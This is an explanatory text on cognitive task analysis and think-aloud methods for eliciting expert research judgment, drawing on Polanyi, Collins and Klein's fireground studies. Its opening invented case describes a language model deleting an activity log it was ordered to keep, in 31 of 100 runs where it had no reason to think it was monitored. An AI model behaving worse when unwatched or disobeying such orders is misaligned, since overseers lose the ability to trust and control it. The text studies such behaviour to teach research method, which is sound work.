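# Cognitive task analysis and think-aloud methods for eliciting expert research judgment

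## Research judgment and the attempt to put it into words

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide while doing a task. Psychologists developed most of these methods for work such as firefighting, nursing and flying, where an experienced person acts quickly and well but has trouble explaining how afterwards. Experienced scientists have the same trouble. A published paper contains the experiments that worked, in an order that makes sense in hindsight. It seldom records how the researchers decided which experiment to run next, when to drop a project, or whether a strange result was real. Researchers often call the ability to make those decisions well "research judgment" or "taste", and newcomers mostly pick it up by working beside someone who has it.

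The following case is invented but ordinary in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. A junior researcher wants to know whether a language model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching. She gives the model an office task, some files and an order never to delete the activity log. In half of the runs she adds a paragraph explaining that the company monitors everything. The model deletes the log in 31 of 100 runs without that paragraph and in none of the 100 runs with it. She shows the chart to a colleague with ten years' experience, who opens five of the monitored runs, scrolls to the end of the instructions and finds the problem in about a minute. The extra paragraph pushed the text over a length limit, so the software cut off the last part, which listed the commands the model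 could use. In those runs the model had no way to delete anything.

He could have done several things differently in that minute:

- He took the zero as a warning. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, and a drop from 31 to three or four would have looked more believable to him than a drop to nothing.
- He suspected a bug (an error in code or configuration, so that the experiment run is not the one intended) before he gave any thought to what the result might mean.
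- He opened the monitored runs, where nothing had happened. She had spent her morning reading the 31 deletions, which were more interesting.
- He read transcripts when he could have repeated the test. A repeat would have cost an hour and produced the same zero.
- He stopped after five.

Each of these is a decision point, a moment when the person could reasonably have done something else. The zero is a cue, something the expert notices that changes what he does. Almost none of this will appear in writing. The entry in the lab's log will be "fixed cut-off prompt in monitored runs, rerunning", and if she asks how he knew, he will probably answer that the zero looked wrong, which is true but won't help her much with the next chart.

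### What alignment researchers do all day

Three activities fill most of a researcher's time, and one person may do all of them in a week. In a training run, a researcher adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, by feeding it examples or by rewarding some outputs over others. Alignment researchers often train an existing model a little further to remove a behaviour or plant one on purpose. In a behavioural test like the one above, they put the model in a situation many times and count what it does, often using a second model to grade the results. The third activity, interpretability, is the study of the computation inside the model. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect, for instance, whether the model treats a statement as true.

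Day to day, the research consists of writing code, waiting for jobs to finish, reading model output and studying plots, so an observer sees very little of the skill involved. Researchers also lack known answers to check their judgments against. A chemist can check a new assay against a sample of known concentration, but nobody can supply a model that has certainly come to deceive its users on its own. Researchers can plant the behaviour in a model to have something known to look for, but they must then judge whether it resembles deception that arises without planting.

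### Why experts cannot simply list what they know

If the junior researcher asked her colleague for his rules, he probably wouldn't have a list to give her, partly because he is so practised. With practice, steps that once took conscious attention no longer need it, a change that psychologists call automaticity. A driver who thought about every gear change as a learner may get home ten years later unable to recall making any. People can report roughly what they attended to, so the steps an expert has practised most are the most likely to be missing from his account. Seamster, Redding and Kaempf (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis in Aviation*, treat automated skills as a type that needs its own analysis. Traditional task analysis divides a job into visibly distinct tasks and then identifies the skills each one requires, while they break the skills themselves down into cognitive components.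 Experts may omit up to 70% of the steps and decisions when describing a task, according to Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, thought the difficulty went deeper than habit. The line that "we can know more than we can tell" is his, from *The Tacit Dimension*, and his favourite illustration was the bicycle. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, wrote out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. When the bicycle tips by an angle α, the rider must steer into a curve on that side whose radius r is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

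r ∝ v²/α

People can ride a bicycle well without ever having seen the rule that describes how they keep their balance. Michael Polanyi explained that a rider attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small movements without attending to them. Turning attention to the parts can disrupt the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and seizes up. Asking researchers to talk while they work may disrupt their thinking in the same way.

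Polanyi also had some experimental evidence. In work from 1949, Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when questioned. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the finding in 1956, then accepted it in 1960 after surveying the whole field. So people can learn a regularity without being able to state it. But this regularity was very simple, and Polanyi wanted to extend the argument to scientific discovery. He held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start an inquiry, and he described scientific intuition as "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right". He linked the experiment to science by claiming that discovery works like perception, only over a wider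 range. He called this his basic assumption, and the shock experiment does not test it.

Polanyi was less absolute than his admirers sometimes suggest. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he granted that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its elementary acts, recover some of what the performer could not say and may be useful in training. But he considered them always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover the knack of putting the pieces together. His account leaves room for interviews and recordings to recover some tacit knowledge, but it does not indicate how much.

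### Unwritten knowledge and uncodifiable skill

Experts "cannot tell" what they know in two situations, which an interviewer has to distinguish. Unwritten knowledge could be stated, but nobody has done so. An uncodifiable skill cannot be passed on without practice, however full the description. Good questions can elicit unwritten knowledge, but for an uncodifiable skill they yield at best a description of what to practise.

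The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied how physicists learn experiments from one another since the early 1970s, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010). Relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone made the effort, somatic of things the body can do, like balancing on a bicycle, and collective of things that belong to a society, like the rules of a language. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins told two reviewers of the book that relational knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realize that the other person needs to be told.

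His main division groups relational with somatic knowledge, since science could in principle explain both, and sets collective knowledge apart because, as far as anyone can foresee, nobody can make it explicit. An interviewer trying to convey an expert's judgment to other people needs a slightly different division, because even a complete physics of cycling would not teach anyone to ride. For that purpose, relational knowledge is unwritten knowledge, and somatic and collective knowledge are both uncodifiable skill.

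All three kinds appear in the minute with the chart. "Read the runs where nothing happened" is relational, because the older researcher could say it in one sentence if he thought it worth saying. Seeing at a glance that a transcript looks off is closer to what Polanyi's medical students struggle for weeks to learn from lung X-rays. A sense of how much evidence colleagues will want before they believe that a model is deceiving anyone is collective. Collins would compare it to the knowledge of a master baker. He argues that machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgment of how imperfect a loaf may be, because that standard belongs to the people who buy and bake bread.

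A learner cannot easily tell which kind is missing. As Collins points out, the three usually occur together and look alike to an outsider, and each seems to require time with someone who has the knowledge. So the fact that people usually acquire research taste through apprenticeship is weak evidence that taste cannot be written down.

The best illustration is a measurement that physicists outside Russia failed to repeat for about twenty years, as Collins (2001) describes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. Q measures how slowly a crystal's ringing dies away, and builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. A group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent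 a week in Glasgow, without getting a single high reading. The Glasgow team then tried, alone, twenty ways of suspending one crystal over three weeks. The Moscow physicist came back in June 1999, and after another week of very long days they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins lists five things that such visits can pass on:

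1. Tricks that the expert conceals, or that a journal has no room for.
2. Details the expert does not think to mention and the visitor does not think to ask about.
3. Things one can only point at or feel.
4. Habits that matter without either party realising it.
5. Abilities that nobody understands, such as forming a grammatical sentence in one's own language.

The fifth, he says, played no major part in the sapphire case, and he suggests that adding a little information to experimental reports would help others repeat results. On his account, then, much of what two decades of papers had failed to convey could be told or shown. But the visits also persuaded the Glasgow team that the Russian figure was right, which kept them going through months of failure. The effect of what they learned therefore cannot be separated from the effect of their persistence.

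The list is also a rough guide to method. A well-chosen question can bring out the first two items. For the third, the interviewer needs the actual plot or transcript on the screen. Habits that neither the interviewer nor the researcher recognises have to be observed, because the researcher will never think to mention them.

### Where the methods came from

Hoffman and Militello trace cognitive task analysis to several independent origins around 1980, when people at many laboratories began doing work they called by that name. Three earlier or parallel lines of work shaped the methods now relevant to research judgment.

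One was a practical failure in artificial intelligence. Expert systems, the field's commercial hope in the 1970s and 1980s, were programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford University, used such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Engineers got the rules by interviewing specialists, which turned out to be the slow part of the work. Doctors and geologists offered textbook rules and remembered exceptions only after seeing the program reach a silly conclusion. The if-then format also left out some expertise, because engineers tended to notice what fit the rules and miss what experts recognised by eye.

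Meanwhile, psychologists studying problem solving had been asking people to talk while they worked. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded subjects speaking aloud as they solved logic problems and number puzzles, and compared the transcripts line by line with the steps of a computer program meant to model their thinking. A transcript of a person saying what passes through their mind while doing a task is called a think-aloud protocol.

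The third line began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked fire commanders about particular fires they had fought and found that the commanders seldom compared options. These interviews developed into the critical decision method, a structured interview in which the interviewer and the expert go through one real past case several times to bring out the decisions in it. Most cognitive task analysis is still done within naturalistic decision making, the research tradition that grew around this work.

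Swaby and colleagues use "cognitive task analysis" as an umbrella term for tools that describe the knowledge and strategies people use to judge situations and make decisions. Their review covers 80 studies of how clinicians decide, published from 1993 to 2019. About 37 used the critical decision method, and 64 looked at routine events, while only three looked at rare ones. The review did not assess the studies for risk of bias, so its counts show that the methods are popular in hospitals but not whether they work there. The Naturalistic Decision Making Association's collection of success stories, *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), lists fields from landmine detection to Olympic coaching, but not scientific research. In most of the listed jobs, the outcome also arrives sooner than in research, where it may take a year to learn whether a project was a good choice.

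Running such a study takes skill. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, looks back on more than thirty years in the field, including a simplified set of techniques that she and a colleague published in 1998 for people without training in cognitive psychology. The field's methods relied on a fair amount of unwritten knowledge, and one of her questions was whether practitioners could use methods like the critical decision method without a long apprenticeship.

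### Three sources of evidence

Evidence about a decision can come from what the person says afterwards, what they say while making it, or the records it leaves. Each would capture a different part of the minute with the chart. A week later, the older researcher could tell an interviewer that a perfect zero made him suspicious, but by then he knows about the cut-off instructions, which may make his reasons seem clearer than they were. A recorder running at the time might have caught him muttering "none at all?" and perhaps nothing more. The lab's files would show exactly when he opened five transcripts, but not why he chose those five.

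| Source | What it needs | Characteristic weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony about past cases | A real case that the researcher remembers in detail, and an interviewer who knows the field well enough to ask about it | Memory smooths the story, and the outcome colours the reasons |
| Speech during work | A task short enough to record, and a researcher willing to talk through it | Practised steps pass without words, and talking can change how the person works |
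| Records left behind | Dated notes, code history and logs, with permission to read them | They preserve what the researcher did, and seldom the options turned down |

Clinical studies rely heavily on what experts say. Of the 80 that Swaby and colleagues reviewed, 73 used interviews, 10 used think-aloud exercises and two used automated capture. Alignment researchers work almost entirely on computers and leave far more records than surgeons do, so studies of them could rely more on those records. The manual *Protocols for CTA* already recommends reading a field's documents as a necessary step before the main interviews.

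Records can also correct an honest expert's mistakes. Collins reports that after the Glasgow physicists had failed for three weeks with the sapphire crystal their Russian colleague had left them, they wrote to him. He checked the Moscow laboratory notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them.

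## How an experienced researcher picks the next experiment

An interviewer who asks "what options did you consider?" assumes that the researcher considered some. Gary Klein ran into this problem when he began working with firefighters. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first fire chief Klein interviewed warned him that the interview would be short, because the chief didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. Klein would have learned nothing if he had taken the chief at his word, but if he had insisted on hearing the options, the chief might have made some up. People interviewing researchers can make the same two mistakes, and they can avoid them by learning the main accounts of how experienced people choose before writing any questions.

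### Choosing by recognition

In Klein's account of recognition-primed decisions, a person recognises a situation as familiar and checks the first workable action without comparing options. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes three versions of this account, from simple to complex.

In a simple match, the person recognizes the kind of situation they are in. That recognition brings goals that make sense, cues worth watching, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action, which the person then takes. The older researcher in the invented case of the deleted logs fits this well. He saw a perfect zero and took it for the sort of number a broken run produces. His goal became finding the fault, he expected something to be missing from the transcripts, and the usual action was to open a few.

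People turn to diagnosis when a situation is unfamiliar or something unexpected happens. A firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house became very hot and very quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein's explanation is that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

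People also diagnose a situation by looking for a story that would explain the facts. In Klein's example, an Israeli general had to decide what to do about an unidentified airliner that had seemed about to land and then fled west. He tried to imagine a legitimate pilot doing that in good faith, could not, and had the plane forced down. It was a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course. Alignment researchers risk the same mistake when they rule out an innocent explanation for what a model did because they can't think of one.

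In the third version, the person tests an action by imagining it. One commander arrived at a highway overpass to find a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign. He imagined his crew fastening the standard harness and saw that they would have to turn her over. He rejected it, then rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, and could not think of a simple way to use the strap differently. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

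Someone who takes the first action that seems workable will sometimes miss a better one, and so will a researcher who runs the first sensible experiment. In one rescue, a commander chose a belt made for firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman being rescued slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

### The evidence from fire commanders

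The rescue comes from the study behind the model. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. They expected that commanders short of time would narrow the choice to two options and compare those. Each officer described a demanding incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over the timeline and asked about the options and reasons at each decision point. The 32 incidents yielded 156 decision points. The researchers coded these, which means they sorted them into defined categories so that they could count them:

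- At 127 points (81%), the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and acted on it.
- At 18 (under 12%), he deliberately weighed options against each other.
- At 11, he had to invent a course of action.

The interviews were biased against this result. The interviewers first tried to get an account of rules or deliberation, and accepted another kind of account only when the officer could describe neither. They also asked about difficult incidents, where deliberation should be most common.

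The count is less reliable than it looks. Every decision point needs an alternative, but the commanders usually couldn't name one. The interviewers then asked about options a novice might foolishly consider, and sometimes suggested options themselves. Each alternative that came from the interviewer and had never occurred to the commander added a decision point, which almost by definition was counted as recognition. The researchers called this part of the analysis largely inferential. Coding took three to seven hours per incident, and they did not formally check whether two coders would agree. A later test of the coding methods found agreement of 87% to 94%.

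The study also could not rule out that commanders compared options without being aware of it. Klein thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed they had. He gave three reasons for believing the commanders: people probably can't carry out an analysis in under a minute, every commander firmly denied comparing options, and the strategy they described made more sense. The first reason does not apply to research, where people have hours or weeks to decide.

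Klein and colleagues (1993) put the fireground result beside four later studies:

| Who decided | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, including trivial decisions | 156 | 80% |
| Expert city fire commanders, hard decisions only | 48 | 58% |
| Novice city fire commanders, hard decisions only | 33 | 46% |
| Commanders at forest fires | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first days of training | 55 | 42% |
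| Experienced design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The well-known 80% figure for recognition includes trivial decisions. When the researchers counted only hard ones, recognition accounted for roughly half, though they classed a decision as comparison on any sign that someone had contrasted two options, even if the person gave up halfway. At the forest fires, commanders used recognition for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire, but only 39% of those about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

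None of these studies tested the model on scientists or machine-learning researchers. The design engineers come closest, because they worked on technical problems without time pressure and still relied on recognition more often than on comparing options. Klein later reviewed the model's record with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on the errors of intuition. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations among the fields where others have replicated the model. The model is a reasonable guess for researchers, and a study of them should be able to show that it is wrong.

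### Choosing by comparison

Statisticians have a well-developed account of how one ought to choose an experiment. The researcher lists the possible explanations and gives each a probability, then lists the possible experiments. For every experiment she works out what results it could give and how far each would change those probabilities. She picks the one that removes the most uncertainty for its cost. The usual measure of uncertainty, in bits, is

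U = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over the explanations, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely explanations give one bit, and certainty gives zero. The expected gain from an experiment is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain:

gain = U(now) − Σ P(result) × U(after that result)

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe to pick out statements that a language model treats as false, and the probe is right 94% of the time. Either the probe is detecting something in the model that tracks truth, or it is detecting a quirk in how the false statements are worded. She thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The figures below are invented.

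| Follow-up | Result to look for | Chance if it tracks truth | Chance if it tracks wording | Hours | Gain in bits | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the statements the probe scored highest | An obvious pattern in the wording | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Try the same probe on a new subject, worded differently | Accuracy holds up | 80% | 10% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Train a new probe at every layer (stage of computation) of the model | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | 70% | 50% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

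The experiment on the new subject has a 45% chance of showing that accuracy holds up, which would raise her confidence in the truth explanation from 50% to 89%. Otherwise, her confidence would drop to 18%. She expects the result to reduce her uncertainty from 1 bit to an average of 0.60 bits, a gain of 0.40 bits. But she expects to learn more per hour from half an hour of reading, so she should read first.

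The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the six percentages. Interviewers are after this kind of unwritten knowledge, such as the fact that a wording quirk shows up on a quick read about half the time. The method also can't add a fourth experiment to the list. Presumably few researchers write out such calculations, but some may do a rough version in their heads, and those who say they choose by feel may have learned roughly the right ranking.

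Intuition is sometimes demonstrably worse than calculation. In a 1971 study, Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. As Kahneman and Klein retell it, these experts made inferior choices when they followed their intuitions, and failed to apply rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman strongly advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead. Klein's model describes how people decide, but it is not a recommendation for at least this part of experimental design.

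### Choosing by search

Both accounts assume that the person already knows what is in question, but researchers often don't. Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, taught 20 adults to use an electronic device and then asked them to discover what one of its unfamiliar functions did. Some found their hypotheses by searching their memories, others by generalising from the results of experiments. In a second study, people had to propose hypotheses before they could run any experiments. Klahr and Dunbar found that those who failed to think of the right rule at that stage discovered it later only by generalising from results.

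Klahr and Dunbar concluded that scientific reasoning is a search through two spaces, possible hypotheses and possible experiments, and that progress in each affects the other. Klahr later described each space as having stored knowledge, ways of moving from one candidate to another, and rules of thumb that keep the search manageable.

It helps an interviewer to distinguish researchers who run an experiment to test an explanation from those who run one because they have no explanation yet. The second group can't say how likely each result was under each hypothesis, and an interviewer who presses them for it will get an answer reconstructed after the fact. It is better to ask whether they had an explanation in mind when they started the run.

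In *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, Schunn and Klahr added two more spaces, one for ways of representing data and one for kinds of experimental procedure, after analysing how people performed in a simulated discovery task. Alignment research has needed both. For example, researchers could not have got the idea of planting deception in a model by recognising a typical action, because there was no typical action yet. However, the 1988 subjects were adults with an unfamiliar gadget whose function had a right answer. Showing that specialists search the same way in a field they have worked in for a decade would take a separate study.

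### Where recognition gives out

Klein expected people to compare options rather than rely on recognition when the data are abstract and numerical, when there are many possible combinations, when different parties disagree, and when someone has to justify the choice. Most of these conditions are common in machine-learning labs. Results are numerical, a training run has dozens of settings that interact, and a researcher who wants a large share of the lab's computers has to argue for it. Klein's conditions therefore suggest that researchers will compare options more than fire commanders do.

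He also warned that recognition can cause tunnel vision when the task is to foresee the worst thing an enemy might do. A researcher choosing a control experiment faces much the same problem, because the control has to rule out the most damaging alternative explanation, not just a familiar one.

One incident in the fireground study looks more like research than the others. An oil tank at a pumping station ruptured in midwinter and caught fire, and none of the small-town departments that came had seen anything like it. Klein and colleagues describe the chiefs as effectively novices. The chiefs argued for two days and spent the third planning. They weighed options or had to construct one at 12 of the 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 at all the other incidents. The fire burned for a week and went out largely because the chiefs called in consultants who had fought fires of that size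 and saw at once what to do.

The chiefs still had their expertise, but it did not cover this fire. An experienced interpretability researcher who moves to a new kind of model may be in the same position for some months. Interviews from that period will contain more deliberation than usual, but this is not evidence that the researcher lacks skill.

### When a researcher's intuition deserves trust

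A quick, confident decision based on recognition can still be wrong. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning things the expert can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Confidence is not evidence that an intuition is sound, because people can't tell by introspection whether it came from skill. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

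A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because better play reliably improves the odds, even though good players lose hands. Their review did not cover choices of experiment or research direction, so the discussion below applies their conditions to those choices by inference.

Debugging a run meets both conditions fairly well. The same fault tends to produce the same symptoms, and a researcher who suspects a cut-off prompt can fix it, rerun the test and know within hours whether that was the cause. Someone who has done this several hundred times has probably learned real cues. The exception is a bug that produces the result everyone hoped for, because nobody looks for it and so nobody gets feedback. As a result, a researcher can become very good at explaining disappointing results but remain poor at questioning the ones they wanted.

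Researchers get good feedback on only some parts of choosing an experiment. A researcher soon finds out whether an experiment was feasible, how long it took and whether the result was readable, so her intuitions about those things should be good. She almost never finds out whether a different experiment would have told her more, because she didn't run it. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Confidence earned in one part of the job may carry over to another where it isn't justified. An interviewer can reduce this risk by asking separately "how did you know it would work?" and "how did you know it was the right thing to test?"

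Choosing a research direction poorly meets the conditions for reliable intuition. A researcher who spends three years on each direction makes about ten attempts in a thirty-year career, and the outcome of each depends on execution, luck and what other groups were doing as well as on the choice. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which experts' long-term political and economic forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and they blame the environment rather than the experts. Research may be more predictable than world history, so the comparison may not be exact, but the chance to learn is clearly missing. Machine learning also changes so quickly that lessons from the models of five years ago may no longer hold.

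The feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example of what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. A senior researcher's enthusiasm can work a little like that. It brings students, money and computers to a direction, which then produces papers that seem to confirm the original hunch.

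Interviews about research directions can still show what a respected researcher attends to and which arguments persuaded him, but not whether those arguments lead to good projects. Asking a second senior researcher who learned in the same environment won't settle that question.

### One transcript, two readings

The transcript below is invented. A researcher has just seen the 94% from the probe described earlier and is talking aloud as he decides what to do.

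> "Ninety-four. Huh. That's the kind of high you get when it's reading the wording. So I'd run it on the city statements. What would that look like... we've got true ones and false ones, but the false ones are all longer, so it could just go by length. Okay, trim them first. Then that works. I could do every layer as well, I suppose, but that won't tell me which of the two it is. City run's half a day. Yeah. Do that."

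Someone who expects recognition will read it one way, and someone who expects a comparison of options will read it another:

| Phrase | Read as recognition | Read as comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "the kind of high you get when" | He knows the type of result, and the action comes with it | He is giving more weight to one explanation |
| "What would that look like" to "trim them first" | He imagines one action, finds a flaw and repairs it | He improves an option before scoring it, and should do the same with the others |
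| "I could do every layer as well" | An afterthought, once he has settled on the city run | A second option, rejected because it yields little information |
| "half a day" | A check that the action is feasible | A cost to set against other costs |

Most of the phrases fit either reading, so their order is better evidence than their content. The order favours recognition, because he names the city run before any alternative, puts all his effort into making it work, and mentions the layers only once it does. Under the strict coding rule in Klein's studies, however, the one remark about layers would be enough to class the whole decision as a comparison. Anyone who codes such transcripts should decide beforehand whether an option that is mentioned and immediately dropped counts, and should report the results both ways. The words "which of the two" also show that he has two explanations in mind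 and wants an experiment to distinguish between them, as the search account predicts.

Better evidence of comparison would be a sentence that rates two options on the same scale, such as "the city run tells me more, but it's four times the work", or a return to an option he had already dropped. Better evidence of recognition is harder to specify. A reference to an earlier case ("the last time a probe came out this high") would help, but its absence would not count against recognition. In the fireground study, the interviewers asked specifically about remembered cases and found that such cases had guided only three of the 156 decisions. The commanders had fought so many fires that individual fires had merged into types.

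He also never mentions reading the highest-scoring statements, which was the best use of his first half hour given the invented figures. He may have taken the first workable experiment and stopped looking, like the commander who didn't think of the rope. Or he may have read them that morning, or dismissed the idea too quickly to mention it. An interviewer can ask later, but "why didn't you just read the top ones?" may introduce an option he never considered. His answer would then be a new judgment that sounds like a memory. For every option, the notes should record whether he or the interviewer named it first.

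## Interviewing researchers about past decisions

An experienced researcher who is asked how she chooses experiments will probably describe how a sensible person would choose them. The critical decision method instead has her talk through one real case four times, each for a different purpose. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) presents the method as an extension of the critical incident technique, an older kind of interview about particular events. The older technique yields a description of what somebody did (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024, *Cognitive Task Analysis*), while the critical decision method uses the event to find out what the person noticed and thought.

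The examples below continue the invented case of the probe that picked out false statements with 94% accuracy. When the researcher ran it on the statements about cities, its accuracy was only 58%. Four months later he has a working probe and a draft paper, and an interviewer wants to know what he decided in between.

### Four passes through one case

Brown and colleagues consider a case usable only if the interviewee personally made the decisions and their actions affected the outcome. In science, the first condition excludes many projects that a professor supervised from a distance. Price, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, added long-serving postdocs and staff scientists to their biology sample because the professors were often too far from the experiments. The critical decision method normally calls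 for an unusual, difficult event, but Price and colleagues accepted any problem whose steps the person could remember in detail. If someone couldn't think of one, they asked about that person's latest paper. A study of how researchers judge strange results could open with "Tell me about a result in the past year that you weren't sure you believed."

The researcher then tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer speaks only to bring him back to it. His account takes four minutes and makes his decisions sound inevitable. He says the probe did badly on the cities because of negations such as "Lyon is not in Spain", so he trained a new one on statements with and without "not", and it got 86% on a third subject. Afterwards, the interviewer asks what led up to these events and whether anything happened later.

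In the second pass, the interviewer retells the story from her notes in the researcher's vocabulary, after warning him that she has probably got things wrong. He interrupts almost at once to say that he didn't spot the negations straight away. He first spent a day and a half training probes at other layers, none of which did better. The two of them then put the events in order on paper or sticky notes and mark the decision points. Power and Alison asked the emergency commanders they interviewed to imagine a film of the incident and name the scenes it would need.

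Marking decision points can be difficult. In *Structured Analysis of Critical Decision Method Data*, a worked example from interviews with paramedics, Harenčárová assumed that a decision precedes every action, but labeled only important decisions and those that no action followed immediately. Researchers take hundreds of small actions a week, so a study of them needs a similar rule, and the interviewers should write it down before the first interview.

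The third pass takes each marked point in turn. The interviewer now asks deepening questions, which are follow-ups about one decision point. These are adapted from a list that Brown and colleagues give, and reworded for the moment he saw the 58%:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Cues | "What was on your screen? What did you look at next?" |
| Expectations | "What number had you expected?" |
| Goals | "What were you trying to get done that week?" |
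| Alternatives | "Did you think of doing anything else?" |
| Missing information | "Was there anything you wanted to know and couldn't find out?" |
| Experience | "Did it remind you of anything?" |
| Confidence | "How sure were you that the probe could be saved?" |

His answers explain much more than his first account did. With 2,000 statements, 58% was too far from 50% to be luck, so the probe had learned something. After the other layers failed, he scored the plain and negated statements separately and got 90% on the plain ones and 26% on the negated ones. Random guessing would have got about half the negated ones right, so the probe had to be responding to something consistent, probably whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not".

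In the last pass, the interviewer asks what-if questions. Power and colleagues asked hospital consultants how a novice might have handled a disputed referral to intensive care, what they themselves would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give. The consultants often answered the first question with mistakes they had seen less experienced doctors make. An interviewer can ask about such mistakes directly: "Have you seen a student get a number like this? What did they do?" Price and colleagues found that people who supervised beginners closely were especially informative, because they had seen beginners fail.

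According to Harenčárová, the whole interview takes one and a half to two hours. A two-hour interview often produces 20 to 30 pages of transcript.

### The written product

The four passes leave remarks about any one decision scattered across the transcript, so the analyst has to gather them. Harenčárová does this in five steps. She first charts the information, actions and decisions in chronological order, then writes a short summary of the incident that connects them. Third, she fills in a table with columns for cues, situation assessment, decision, reason and goal. Fourth, she marks whatever the study is about (uncertainty, in her case), and fifth, she compares the marked items across incidents.

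One row of her table concerns an elderly man choking in a retirement home. The cue was the call saying he was turning blue. The paramedics took the resuscitation kit and left the stretcher because it would have slowed them down. Their goal was to reach him quickly with everything they needed to keep him alive. Several cells in the table are blank because the paramedics gave no reason for some actions.

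For research judgment, the more useful columns are the ones a learner could act on. The table for the probe might look like this:

| Decision | Cues | Options, and who named them | Likely novice error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score plain and negated statements separately | 58% is too high for guessing; other layers gave the same | Drop the probe (he did) | Keep trying layers until one scores well by luck |
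| Train on both kinds of statement | 26% is far below guessing, so the error is systematic | Remove the negated statements from the test (interviewer did) | Remove them and report 90% |
| Test on a third subject | He had designed the new training around the city errors | Report the city score (he did) | Report the city score |
| Stop at 86% and write up | None given | None given | None given |

The last row should stay as it is. Either he stopped for a reason he can't put into words or he had a deadline, and an interviewer who fills the cells with something plausible will hide which it was.

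### When a shorter interview is enough

Applied cognitive task analysis, a simplified set of techniques from Militello and a colleague, starts from a kind of task and collects examples from many occasions. The interviewer asks the expert to divide the task into three to six steps, draws them as linked circles in a task diagram, and asks which step takes the most difficult thinking. The diagram takes up to 30 minutes, according to *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018).

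The interviewer then does a knowledge audit of the hardest step, which can take up to two hours. The questions come from research on how experts differ from novices, and most ask for an example. Some ask about times when the expert noticed something others missed, spotted a deviation from the norm, or disagreed with the equipment. In alignment research, the "equipment" might be the model that grades transcripts, so the interviewer could ask, "Has the grader ever scored a run differently than you would have after reading it yourself?"

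Some researchers add a simulation interview, in which the expert works through a prepared case and says what they would notice and do at each stage. Because every expert gets the same case, differences between their answers come from the experts and not from the cases they happened to remember. The whole procedure produces a cognitive demands table, which lists the difficult parts of the task, why they are difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use.

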